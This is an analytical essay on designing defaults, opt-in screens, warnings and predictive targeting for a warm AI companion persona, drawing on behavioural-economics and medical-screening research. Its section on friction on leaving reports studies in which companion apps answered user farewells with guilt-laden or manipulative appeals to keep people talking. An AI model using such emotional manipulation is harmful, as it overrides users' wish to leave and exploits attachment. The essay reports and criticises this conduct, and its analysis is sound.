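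It is also unclear whether offering an opt-in persona counts as causing harm, since the user's choice comes between the company and the injury. Some philosophers put removing a barrier to harm in a separate category, which is easier to justify than causing harm and harder to justify than allowing it. The same encyclopedia entry notes Fiona Woollard's argument that how the distinction between causing and allowing harm applies to designers of machines depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish. Still, a persona that a company switches on is more clearly the company's doing than one a user seeks out, which supports giving harm more weight when the persona is on by default.

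### Does protecting people override their choices?

Camerer and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose "asymmetric paternalism", which favours rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and place little burden on others. A reminder that the persona can be switched off would meet this standard. Making the persona opt-in does not meet it in the running example, because hundreds of people who would benefit from the persona make the mistake of never turning it on.

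Sunstein (2017) argues in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* that active choice doesn't avoid paternalism. Some people would rather not choose, because they are busy, expect to choose badly or don't want to be responsible for the result. Forcing them to choose for their own good overrides that preference. Sunstein proposes "simplified active choosing", which asks people to choose but lets them accept a default instead. The designer still needs a good default for those who accept it.

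In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?*, Sunstein (2014) finds a strong case for a default when a decision is complex and unfamiliar, whereas active choice suits people who understand the subject and have diverse needs. A warm persona is hard to judge by this test because users' needs differ, which favors active choice, but new users don't understand the risk, which favors a default.

Removing the persona is the most paternalistic option. Sunstein accepts in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that very strong evidence might justify a ban that protects people from their own mistakes. Existing trials of warm chatbots found no average effect on health, so they provide far too little evidence to justify a ban for adults in general.

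### When does consent shift responsibility?

In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon contrasts a climber who signs a waiver accepting the risks of a climbing wall with someone who was warned of a loss but absent-mindedly failed to avoid it. The climber agreed to the risk, while the absent-minded person only had a chance to avoid the loss. A user who reads a clear warning and turns on the persona resembles the climber, but one who never opened the settings menu is at most like the absent-minded person, and may not have been warned.

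A chance to avoid harm can still matter. Alex Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* explains Scanlon's view that people may lose their complaint about a harm if they had opportunities that generally lead people to avoid it. By that standard, if a feature would harm 100 users, an off switch that only 20 of them use is inadequate, while an opt-in step that keeps out 90 looks much better. Voorhoeve objects to how Scanlon values opportunities and would look at the outcomes a person can achieve by choosing.

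A harm shouldn't count for less just because the user could have avoided it. Pedestrians could avoid traffic accidents by staying at home, but those who are hit still have a claim to medical care. They had a good reason to go out, just as a lonely person has a good reason to try an AI companion.

If consent does reduce the company's responsibility, harm should count less when the user has consented. For example, harm might count three times as much as benefit if the user never chose the persona, but only 1.5 times as much if they chose it after a clear warning.

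| Arrangement | Weight of 3 for all harm | Weight of 1.5 after informed choice |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | −690 | −690 |
| Active choice | −160 | +590 |
| Opt-in, 10% of harmed users join | +240 | +390 |
| Opt-in, 60% of harmed users join | −1,260 | −360 |

With the discount for consent, active choice is best whether the opt-in rate is 10% or 60%. Without it, the designer should choose opt-in at 10% and remove the feature at 60%. Whether users' consent is valid can therefore matter as much as the basic harm weight.

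That validity is doubtful when the harm includes impaired judgement. New users don't know how the persona will affect them, and long-term users may be too attached to give it up. An adult can knowingly accept a risk of dependence, but a warning about "emotional attachment" gives them little idea of what being unable to stop is like. A choice made on the first day is also weak evidence of consent to what happens months later. The discount should therefore shrink as use continues, unless the user chooses again while still able to give the persona up.

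### Whose verdict counts?

The harm weight matters only once someone has decided who is harmed. John Stuart Mill thought ordinary people know far more about their own interests than anyone else could, and Sunstein quotes this argument to defend people who prefer not to choose. But users may judge the persona one way while using it and another way on reflection, and an outside measure may disagree with both judgments.

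Suppose again that each of the 100 harmed users gains 3 units of enjoyment and loses 13 in sleep and friendships without noticing the connection. If asked today, all 1,000 users would say the persona is good for them, and leaving it on for everyone would seem to produce 2,100 units of benefit and no harm. If the 100 understood its effects on them, they would each report a net loss of 10, and the total would be 800. An outside measure covering only sleep and friendships would show a loss of 13 for each of them. If the other 900 users gained only enjoyment, that measure would show no effect on them, and the persona would look harmful whatever weight was given to harm.

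The reflective verdict is the best standard of the three because it includes enjoyment as well as costs the user hasn't noticed. It is also the hardest to obtain, because attached users may defend the persona and people who have just lost it may miss it too much to judge. A developer could show users how their sleep and social life had changed and ask whether they would choose the persona again, though such changes may have other causes. Outside measures are useful as evidence for the user to consider. There is a stronger case for letting them override the user's present view when the persona has damaged the user's ability to reflect, but the developer would need evidence of that damage beyond the user's wish to continue.

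## Who turns a risky feature on, and whom does friction stop?

An opt-in default makes the mix of users safer only if the people a feature would harm turn it on less often than the people it would help. If both groups turn on a warm persona at the same rate, opt-in reduces harm and benefit in the same proportion. In the running example, 30% of the 900 users the persona would help opt in, so whether the mix becomes safer depends on how many of the 100 it would harm also opt in.

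| Share of the 100 who opt in | Harmed users among all who opt in | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 280 (3.6%) | +440 |
| 30% | 30 of 300 (10%) | +240 |
| 60% | 60 of 330 (18%) | −60 |

Insurers face a similar problem, called adverse selection, when the people most likely to make a claim are also the most eager to buy a policy.

### Why people at risk might join more often

Loneliness is the most obvious reason. People who lack company have more to hope for from a companion, and in the survey of Character.AI users, those with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use the service for companionship. Companions may help lonely people more than others, so this pattern is a problem only if lonely people are also more likely to be harmed, and there is little evidence that they are.

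Making a feature opt-in may not protect people who are prone to attachment. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, people who had used companion apps before ended the month more dependent on the chatbot, and such people are probably the quickest to find and switch on a similar feature. People also opt in because they want a feature, and some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

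Habit could make a first-day choice even less informative. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers paid some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people were using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If using less now makes it easier to use less later, using more now probably makes it harder. Participants also consistently underestimated their future social media use, so a new companion user may well end up doing more than they agreed to.

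### Extra steps

In a 1982 model, the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested that a tedious application deters people whose time is valuable, which leaves more welfare benefits for those who need them. But if the application takes mental effort, which is harder for people with less education, it mainly deters the people who need the benefits.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closure of 118 US Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who gets them. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10%, and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The reported numbers imply that nearly 80% of the people who gave up would have qualified, compared with about half of all applicants normally. The largest falls were among people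 with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

The added burdens were fairly small. The average wait at neighbouring offices grew by about 5 minutes, and processing took about 3 days longer. Crowding at those offices explained 54% of the fall in applications, while the longer drive explained only 4%.

Hassle can also screen out people who need help less. Deshpande and Li cite an Indonesian experiment in which making households apply in person for a welfare programme mainly screened out richer ones. In an American experiment, people who received help applying for food assistance were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than those who applied without it, so the paperwork had mostly been stopping people with less need.

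An extra step therefore favors people who are motivated and good with forms or menus, and neither trait makes a companion safe for them. If a company hides a warm persona deep in its settings, most people who would mildly enjoy it won't bother to look, while someone desperate for company is more likely to keep searching. In the example, hiding the persona would stop many of the 900, who each have only 2 units to gain, but few of the 100 if they badly want it.

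### Delays

A delay is meant to curb impulsive use. The app one sec makes people wait a few seconds when they open an app they have chosen to restrict, then lets them continue or go back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. Users turned back on 36% of their attempts, and by the end they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, these changes cut actual openings by 57%.

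A separate online experiment with 500 people used social media videos to test the app's parts one at a time. An explicit option to turn back had the largest effect, and the wait also helped, but a message encouraging people to reflect did not. An "Are you sure?" prompt in front of a companion feature may therefore be ineffective, because it resembles the reflection message.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, studied 1,039 existing users of the same app, one sec, over an average of 13.4 weeks. Over time, users tried to open restricted apps less often, but were more likely to continue after the wait when they did. The researchers take this as a sign of more deliberate use, though people could also have become used to waiting. Users also took breaks from one sec, during which their use of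 the restricted apps seemed to rise.

Everyone in that study had installed one sec and chosen which apps it would restrict, so the delay worked on people who wanted something to stop them. It may do little for someone who doesn't see a problem. A few seconds can interrupt a person who opens an app without thinking, but someone who longs for company every evening will probably still want it after six seconds or even a day.

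Some evidence suggests that interruptions can help the people who most need them. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes MindPhone, an app that asks people, when they unlock their phones, what they intend to do. It reduced habitual use over 14 days, especially among people who started with more problematic use.

### Limits that people set for themselves

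In another part of the 2020 social media experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and social media use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests many knew they would otherwise use social media more than they wanted.

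Take-up was high partly because the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own goals. Most phones and large platforms already have similar tools, but few people use them, in part because companies bury them in settings menus. The researchers therefore suggest prompting people to set limits, or even giving them a default limit they can change.

A self-set limit can suit users with different needs because each person chooses how strict it is. The researchers estimate that poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The first group can leave the limit off and lose little. But limits work best for people who recognise they have a problem and want to fix it. Some of the users a persona harms may not recognise the problem or may not want to fix it.

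People may abandon a tool if they can't extend its limits when they have a good reason, but an instant override barely restrains anyone. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song randomly assigned participants to limits they could override instantly, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all, and are using these data to study the trade-off. The idea behind the wait is that people choose more sensibly about what they will do in a few minutes than about what they will do now.

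Access to the limit tool reduced the time people spent, but it raised overall well-being by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A limit may help even less with an AI companion if the harm comes from what people use it for rather than how long they use it.

### Warnings that change the wrong choices

Warnings meant to correct mistakes can also create them. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a soft-drink market with two kinds of customers. Inattentive people drink too much and ignore health labels. "Health nuts" already drink the right amount, but a label scares them into drinking too little. The label reduces average consumption, as intended, but it makes the health nuts worse off and helps nobody.

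In their model, γ is the amount by which a person overvalues a product, and τ is the amount by which a label changes that person's valuation. The mistake that remains is γ + τ. In a simple market with no taxes, the loss of welfare grows with the average squared mistake, which has two parts:

average of (γ + τ)² = (average of γ + τ)² + variance of (γ + τ)

Most studies of labels measure only whether the average choice moves in the right direction. But a label also changes how much overvaluation of the product varies between people. If γ is a person's overvaluation and τ is the label's effect on their valuation, the variance changes by 2 × Cov(γ, τ) + Var(τ). It falls only if the label reduces valuations most among people who overvalue the product most, and does so consistently enough to outweigh the random variation it adds.

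The researchers tested fuel-economy labels on 1,267 car owners, who chose between hypothetical leases on a car that gets 23 miles per gallon and others that get 30. They estimated each car's value to a person by asking how much that person would pay if fuel were free, then subtracting the cost of fuel for the distance that person drove. People overvalued the less efficient car by an average of $135 a year, and its extra carbon emissions cost everyone else about $50.

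The labels reduced what people would pay for the less efficient car by an average of $59 a year. If everyone had responded by that amount, welfare would have risen by $4.36 per car per year. But the responses had a standard deviation of $174 and were almost unrelated to people's mistakes. This variation reduced welfare by $4.43, so the best estimate is a net loss of 7 cents per car per year, even though the labels moved the average choice in the right direction.

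The drinks experiment involved 2,619 people, about a fifth of whom received a 12-pack they had chosen. Health labels reduced what people would pay for a sugary 12-pack by an average of 43 cents, but had a slightly smaller effect on people who overvalued sugary drinks more. The labels still did a little good overall because people overvalued these drinks by so much. If the government had already set the best possible sugar tax, the labels would have reduced welfare, because the tax would already have corrected the average error and the labels would only have made errors vary more from person to person.

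Graphic health warnings were the most frightening label for sugary drinks, but not the best one. They seemed to reduce demand more than an enlarged nutrition panel did, yet their effect was almost three times smaller on people who said they "definitely" drank sugary drinks more often than they should. People would also pay about $1 to avoid the graphic warning on a 12-pack, but about $2 to have the nutrition panel.

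Allcott, Cohen and colleagues don't expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. The car leases were imaginary, and for drinks they had to infer people's mistakes from a nutrition quiz and a question about self-control. But a warm persona could easily have the same problem. Suppose the 900 users it helps correctly expect to gain 2 units each, while the other 100 expect to gain 3 but will lose 10. If everyone has to choose, all 1,000 turn the persona on, for a total gain of 800 units. Suppose a vague warning then lowers expectations by 3 units among the careful 900 but by only 1 among the others. The 900 decline, the 100 accept, and the total becomes a loss of 1,000. A team that tracked only uptake would see use fall by 90% and think the warning had worked.

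### Comprehension questions

A designer could require people to show that they understand a warning before continuing. In the drinks experiment, labels seemed to have more effect on people who knew less about nutrition, but they had significantly less effect on people with poor self-control. A comprehension question could likewise help someone who doesn't realise that an AI companion's feelings are simulated, but it would do little for someone who knows this and still can't stop talking to it.

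Easy questions stop very few people. In one experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,178 people answered two simple questions about the chatbot conversation they had just had, and the researchers excluded only 17 for a wrong answer. Harder questions would stop more people, but they might mainly exclude people with less education, as the disability office closures did.

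### The boxed warning on antidepressants

Warnings about antidepressants may have stopped the wrong people. In 2003 the FDA, the US drug regulator, warned that the drugs might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. In 2005 it added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label, about patients under 18, and in 2007 it extended this to young adults. The warnings were meant to make doctors monitor patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, according to *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024).

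The concern came from randomised trials. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reports that an FDA committee reviewed 295 trials with 77,000 adults. Among those aged 18 to 24, antidepressants doubled the rate of suicidal thoughts or behaviour compared with placebo, adding five cases per 1,000 people, a number needed to harm (NNH) of 200. Pink Sheet's *FDA Should Add Age Modification To Antidepressant Suicidality Warning, Committee Says* reports that the committee also wanted the label to explain that the risk did not seem to extend beyond young adults and that the drugs might lower it for elderly people.

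Young people received less treatment after the FDA put boxed warnings on antidepressants. The Hospitalist reports that primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer cases of depression in children, after years of rising rates. In 2014 Richard Friedman, a professor at Weill Cornell Medicine, called on the FDA to remove the warnings because diagnoses had fallen and poisonings with psychiatric drugs had risen. Soumerai and colleagues found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and focused on the 11 with the strongest designs. The University of Cincinnati's *Should the FDA reconsider antidepressant boxed warnings?* (2025) reports that the evidence suggests the warnings may have led to fewer depression diagnoses, fewer prescriptions and higher suicide rates. The warnings were meant to make doctors monitor patients more closely, but the review found only one study of whether they did, according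 to HMP Global Learning Network. Soumerai concluded that the warnings may now do more harm than good.

The size of the original risk helps explain how this could happen. If a warning scares 300 of 1,000 young adults away from antidepressants, it prevents one or two cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. But those 300 people go without a drug that might have relieved their depression, and depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

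It is harder to show that the warnings caused deaths. The FDA issued them to the whole country at once, so researchers had to compare outcomes with a projection of earlier trends. A sudden drop in prescriptions just after a prominent warning is good evidence that the warning caused it. A later rise in suicides is weaker evidence, because suicide is much rarer and has many other causes. Some drug poisonings are also accidents rather than suicide attempts. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that the FDA's decision appears to have increased youth suicide. Roger McIntyre, a psychiatrist who wasn't involved in the review, told MDedge that the data suggest the warning unintentionally kept young people from getting adequate care.

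The FDA also replaced a statement that antidepressants' causal role in suicide risk "has been established" with a reference to an increased risk in short-term studies, according to Pink Sheet's *Revised Antidepressant Labeling Drops Language On Suicide Causality*. When it extended the warning to young adults, it added text about the dangers of depression itself. For epilepsy drugs, an FDA panel agreed that there were signs of a suicide risk but opposed a boxed warning because it could do more harm than good.

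A warning about AI companions could have a similar effect if it frightened away isolated people who would benefit from one. The risk is greatest if the warning is vague, because readers can't tell whether it applies to them.

### Friction on leaving

Companies can also make it harder to stop using an app. De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with each companion and then say it was leaving. Five commercial apps answered 374 of 1,000 farewells with an emotional appeal to stay.

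| App | Farewells that met an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

When a user tried to leave, the most common tactic was to suggest that it was too soon. Other tactics were to imply that leaving would hurt the companion, hint at something the user would miss, or describe the companion physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, doesn't use these appeals, so companions can work without them.

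The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. If the chatbot instead said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other appeals kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

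Customers may not quit an app over the most effective tactic. In another experiment, people who read a possessive or needy farewell were more likely to say they would stop using the app than people who read a neutral one. The hint about one more thing, which had kept people talking the longest, had no such effect.

An extra minute is a small harm, and guilt had no measurable effect on these participants' decision to stay. But the chatbot was new to them, and guilt may matter more to long-term users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who feel guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. The paper is openly speculative about causes, but if guilt grows with attachment, friction on leaving will mostly stop the most attached users, including those who most need to leave.

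This weakens the case for having the persona on by default, which relies on harmed users turning it off. In the example, 20 of the 100 turn it off, and the total is +910. If guilt stopped ten of them, the total would fall to +810.

Making an app easier to leave need not hurt its business. In *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage*, Timko and Adena found that design features meant to increase engagement doubled the time people spent in an app. When people could easily adjust these features, they used the app less but were willing to pay more for it.

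### What an opt-in screen should contain

An opt-in screen for a warm persona should describe what the persona does, including that it simulates feelings and may agree with users too readily. It should also list recognisable signs of trouble, such as sleeping less, seeing friends less often, or wanting to stop and being unable to. It shouldn't tell lonely people to stay away, because the evidence doesn't show that companions harm them more than other people.

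The screen should have an equally prominent button for declining, which takes the user straight to the ordinary chatbot. People who accept should set a daily time limit, or choose to have none, before the first conversation. They should be able to lower the limit at once, but an increase should take effect only the next day. The off switch should be within the conversation, and the screen should show where to find it. The persona should respond to a goodbye by saying goodbye. Long forms and difficult quizzes are best left out because they may exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk.

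To find out whom the screen stops, a developer could randomly show new users either this screen or a simple on/off switch. Everyone would first answer the questions that an earlier trial had found useful for predicting who gains and who loses. The developer would then compare opt-in rates separately for the two predicted groups. For the 1,000 users in the example, each version's score would be:

1,800 × (share of helped users who opt in) − 1,000 × (share of harmed users who opt in)

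Suppose 30% of helped users and 60% of harmed users would turn the feature on with a simple switch. Adding a screen that cut the rate among harmed users to 35% would prevent 250 units of harm. The screen would be worth using unless it also deterred more than 125 of the 270 helped users who would have turned the feature on.

If the questions identified harmed users perfectly, about 600 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If only 30% of the flagged users were really at risk, and the screen didn't affect anyone else, each version would need about 6,300 people. The developer should also keep surveying people who decline, because usage data can't show the harm done when the screen frightens away someone the persona would have helped.

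## Can a system predict who will be harmed and set the default for each person?

A personalised default is a starting setting that a company chooses for each user based on what it knows or predicts about them, unlike an ordinary default, which is the same for everyone, or an opt-in screen, which relies on users to choose what suits them. A chatbot could start with a warm persona for most people and a neutral one for those the warm persona would probably harm, and anyone could still change the setting. In the running example, perfect prediction would produce the full +1,800 units even if nobody changed the setting.

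*Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014) found that Facebook users' privacy settings varied with their personality and demographic traits, and proposed starting new users on the settings that similar people prefer. Predicting preferences could backfire with a warm persona. If the 100 harmed users expect to enjoy the persona more than everyone else does, a system trained on preferences or hours of use would turn it on for them first. The system has to predict harm, which is much harder to observe than preferences or use.

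### Defaults matched to age and household

In 2013 the economists Gopi Shah Goda and Colleen Flaherty Manchester reported on an employer that let its staff choose between a traditional pension and a new plan similar to a 401(k). If they made no choice, employees under 45 got the new plan and older employees kept the traditional pension. Goda and Manchester compared people just below and just above the cutoff and found that making a plan the default raised enrolment in it by 60 percentage points.

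A personalised default can therefore be as powerful as an ordinary one, which makes its mistakes hard to undo. People aged 44 and 45 have nearly the same needs, but most 44-year-olds ended up in a different plan from most 45-year-olds. A chatbot that turned its persona off above a certain risk score would separate similar users near the cutoff just as arbitrarily.

The employer knew everyone's age, but when a company has to predict who benefits, the gains can be much smaller than they would be with perfect predictions. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) studied letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. After about 10,000 gas customers in New York State had received the letters for a winter, the researchers used real payments to measure how much each household valued another year of them. The average was just under $3, but 34% of households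 valued the letters at zero or less.

The 2016 working-paper version compares several ways of deciding who gets the letters, for a population of about 20,000 households.

| Arrangement | Households getting letters | Total welfare gain |
|---|---|---|
| Existing opt-out programme | 50% | $4,900 |
| Opt-in, with realistic take-up | 1.5% | $5,100 |
| Personalised default | 50% | $12,600 |
| Everyone chooses correctly, without effort | 40% | $60,700 |

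The 1.5% take-up comes from an Ohio utility that offered free letters to 250,000 customers. The $5,100 is a best case, calculated as if the few who join were those who value the letters most. For the personalised default, Allcott and Kessler trained an algorithm on 20 household characteristics. It more than doubled the gain from the existing programme, or doubled it according to the published version. In the working paper, the algorithm achieved only about a seventh of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought.

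Allcott and Kessler's algorithm also had reasonably good answers to learn from, because the households had received the letters for a winter and could judge what they were worth. Designers of AI companions lack this advantage, because a user may report that a persona is wonderful even while it is harming them.

### How often is a warning flag right?

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. Even for a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the chance that a flag is right depends on how common the risk is.

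| | 10% at risk | 0.15% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users screened | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Users at risk | 100 | 150 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 9,985 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 47% | 1.2% |

When few people are at risk, even a low rate of false alarms among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If the risk is 0.15%, a test with the same sensitivity would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of safe users to about 0.14% for 47% of its flags to be correct.

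Whether a flag is accurate enough depends on what the company does with it. Suppose the company removes the persona from everyone it flags. Each correct flag prevents 10 units of harm and each wrong one takes away 2 units of benefit, so removal does more good than harm if more than one flag in six is correct. If 10% of users are at risk, removing the persona from 80 correctly flagged users and 90 wrongly flagged ones prevents 800 units of harm and gives up 180 units of benefit.

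If 0.15% of users are at risk, removing the persona prevents 1,200 units of harm and gives up nearly 20,000 units of benefit. Removal would be worthwhile only if each harmed user stood to lose more than about 166 units. That could be true if the harm were suicide, but the company would need good evidence that removing the persona prevents suicides.

A mild response can work with a much less accurate flag. Suppose the company instead shows flagged users a reminder of how to turn the persona off, and a fifth of those who are really at risk do so before it harms them. That saves 240 units, so the reminder is worthwhile if the 10,105 people who see it lose less than about 0.024 units each. If they lose almost nothing, the company might as well show it to everyone, including the 30 people at risk whom the test missed. Prediction is most useful for responses that are too burdensome to give everybody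 but do little harm to people flagged by mistake.

### A test that worked

Medicine has at least one clear success with this approach. The HIV drug abacavir causes a hypersensitivity reaction, with symptoms such as fever and rash, in about 5% to 8% of patients. The symptoms clear up quickly when a patient stops taking the drug, but taking it again can be life-threatening. In 2002 two research groups independently linked the reaction to HLA-B\*5701, a variant of an immune-system gene.

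*HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) tested whether screening for the variant prevents the reaction. The trial, PREDICT-1, randomly assigned 1,956 patients in 19 countries to two groups. The researchers tested one group beforehand and kept carriers off abacavir. The other group took the drug without a prior test, and the researchers checked their blood for the variant at the end. Neither patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group.

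About 5.6% of patients carried the variant. Doctors diagnosed the reaction in 7.8% of patients in the unscreened group and 3.4% in the screened group. The researchers then checked these diagnoses with a skin patch containing abacavir, which produces a visible response in people who have had a true reaction. They confirmed 23 reactions among 842 unscreened patients (2.7%) and none among 802 screened patients.

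The drug company GlaxoSmithKline funded the trial, and its employees helped design and analyse it. Mallal owned a company that was seeking a patent on the test. However, bias is less likely because the trial was blinded, and the committee that judged the skin patches did not know which patients carried the variant. Screening also seemed to work outside the trial's mostly white population. In *First large, multicenter, open-label study utilizing HLA-B\*5701 screening for abacavir hypersensitivity* (2008), doctors suspected a reaction in fewer than 1% of patients in a racially diverse North American population.

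Only 47.9% of carriers who took abacavir had a confirmed reaction, so a positive result was right almost exactly as often as the flag in the persona example. Screening still succeeded because the test missed nobody and a false alarm did little harm. All 23 patients with confirmed reactions carried the variant, none of the 794 patients without it had one, and flagged patients could take other HIV drugs. Mallal and colleagues estimate that screening 100 people prevents about four diagnoses of a reaction and denies the drug to two people who would have tolerated it.

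The skin patch also mattered because it gave the researchers a clear outcome to predict. The reaction's symptoms resemble those of infections and reactions to other drugs, and in earlier blinded trials doctors had diagnosed it in 2% to 7% of patients who weren't taking abacavir. If the researchers had relied on doctors' diagnoses alone, the gene test would have seemed to catch only 45% of reactions. Such misdiagnoses had led some researchers to conclude that the test worked badly in racial groups where the variant is rare.

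Nobody has found a single trait, like the gene variant, that all users harmed by a warm persona share. Researchers also have no equivalent of the skin patch, so they can't easily confirm that the persona caused someone's isolation or depression. Abacavir reactions appear within days or weeks, whereas harm from a companion might take months. Even an excellent predictor could look useless when researchers compare its predictions with such a vague and delayed outcome.

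Flagged users have a better alternative in the case of the persona, since they can use the same chatbot with a neutral tone. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold versions just as helpful, and their average health was no different. But a neutral tone may be a poor substitute for someone who wants company and has nobody else to talk to.

### How well can AI systems predict age?

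AI companies try to infer age more often than any other trait, partly because they have legal duties to establish it. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). In August it began moving every user it detected as under 18 to a version called ChatGPT for Teens, which uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). One of the world's most used chatbots therefore already adjusts how companion-like it is to the user's predicted age.

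To estimate a user's age, the system considers what they talk about, when they use ChatGPT and how old their account is, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. It can overrule the date of birth a user gave. An adult who is placed in the teen version can leave it by showing a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, a verification company. The teen version therefore works like a default that adults can leave with some effort, but it is closer to a ban for teenagers.

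OpenAI acknowledges that its age predictions are imperfect, but the help page gives no error rates. Sherwood News relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, which means it correctly identified about 88% of minors. How often the system is right when it flags someone as a minor also depends on how many adults it wrongly flags. If a tenth of users were minors, 91% of flags would be right if the system wrongly flagged 1% of adults, but only 66% would be right if it wrongly flagged 5%.

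Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a Beijing team separate from the researchers who surveyed Character.AI users, built a system that looks for minors using only the text of a conversation. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* reports a test on 1,665 Chinese dialogues in which nobody stated their age. The system found 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of its flags were right.

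Half of the test dialogues came from minors, however, which is probably a much higher share than on most general chatbots. The results imply that the system wrongly flagged about 6% of adults. If only a tenth of users were minors, about 62% of its flags would be right. Accuracy with real users could be better or worse, because the dialogues were synthetic and the researchers deliberately included adults who were easy to mistake for teenagers. People also find the task hard. Fifty adults who read 40 of the dialogues, most chosen to be difficult, were right 72.6% of the time. The researchers advise against using the system's output alone to trigger high-stakes automatic actions.

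An age-prediction system's error rate also depends on how it treats people whose age it can't determine. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested whether AI models would wrongly judge speakers to be over 18 from recordings. In one test, a Gemini model made this mistake in 9.5% of 84 attempts and Nemotron in about 12%. GPT-4o, a much older model than those OpenAI now sells, gave no usable answer in any attempt. Its error rate is 0% if the company using it treats every such speaker as a child, and 100% if it treats them all as adults. In *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI chose the cautious rule of giving people the under-18 version when it isn't confident of their age.

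Age should be one of the easier traits to predict, because everyone has a true age that a document can confirm, so developers can measure and correct their errors. Errors in predicting whether a persona will harm someone are harder to measure and correct. Age is also only a rough guide to that harm, since even a perfect age predictor would miss every adult the persona harms.

### Can a chatbot recognise distress?

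A company could instead look for signs that a user is struggling. Public evidence on how accurately commercial chatbots do this is thin, and some of it is discouraging. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, an organisation that campaigns on children and technology. ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to alert a parent when a child may be in serious danger. It sent no alert when a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, or when a tester on another account wrote about making a plan to end her life. An hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also triggered no alert.

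These tests show that the alerts can miss explicit statements, but they can't show how often the alerts miss real teenagers in danger or worry the parents of teenagers who are safe. The system may also have recognised the distress but not alerted a parent because the case fell below OpenAI's threshold, which would be a problem with the response rather than with detection.

Better detection of distress would still not tell a designer which default to choose, because the persona may be harming a distressed person, helping them, or unrelated to their troubles. If the Replika users who credited the app with reducing their suicidal thoughts were right, a system that turned companions off for suicidal people would have taken help away from them. Distress is also hard to detect before someone has said anything, so looking for it is more useful for noticing trouble after use has begun than for choosing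 a starting setting.

### What the known risk factors are worth

Before the first conversation, a company could ask new users about traits that the earlier studies linked to loneliness or to using chatbots for companionship, such as a strong tendency to become attached to others or a small social network. Heavy use has been the most consistent warning sign, but new users have no history of use.

None of these findings gives the sensitivity or specificity of a test for harm. They mostly predict which users will be doing badly, but the designer needs to know which users will do worse because of the persona.

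A trait can greatly raise the risk of harm and still be a poor predictor of who will be harmed. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 users have a trait that more than triples the risk, so that the persona harms 60 of them (20%) and 40 of the other 700 (5.7%). If the company flagged everyone with the trait, 240 of the 300 flagged users would be people the persona doesn't harm, and the company would miss 40 of the 100 it does. No study has shown that any trait predicts harm from a persona even this well.

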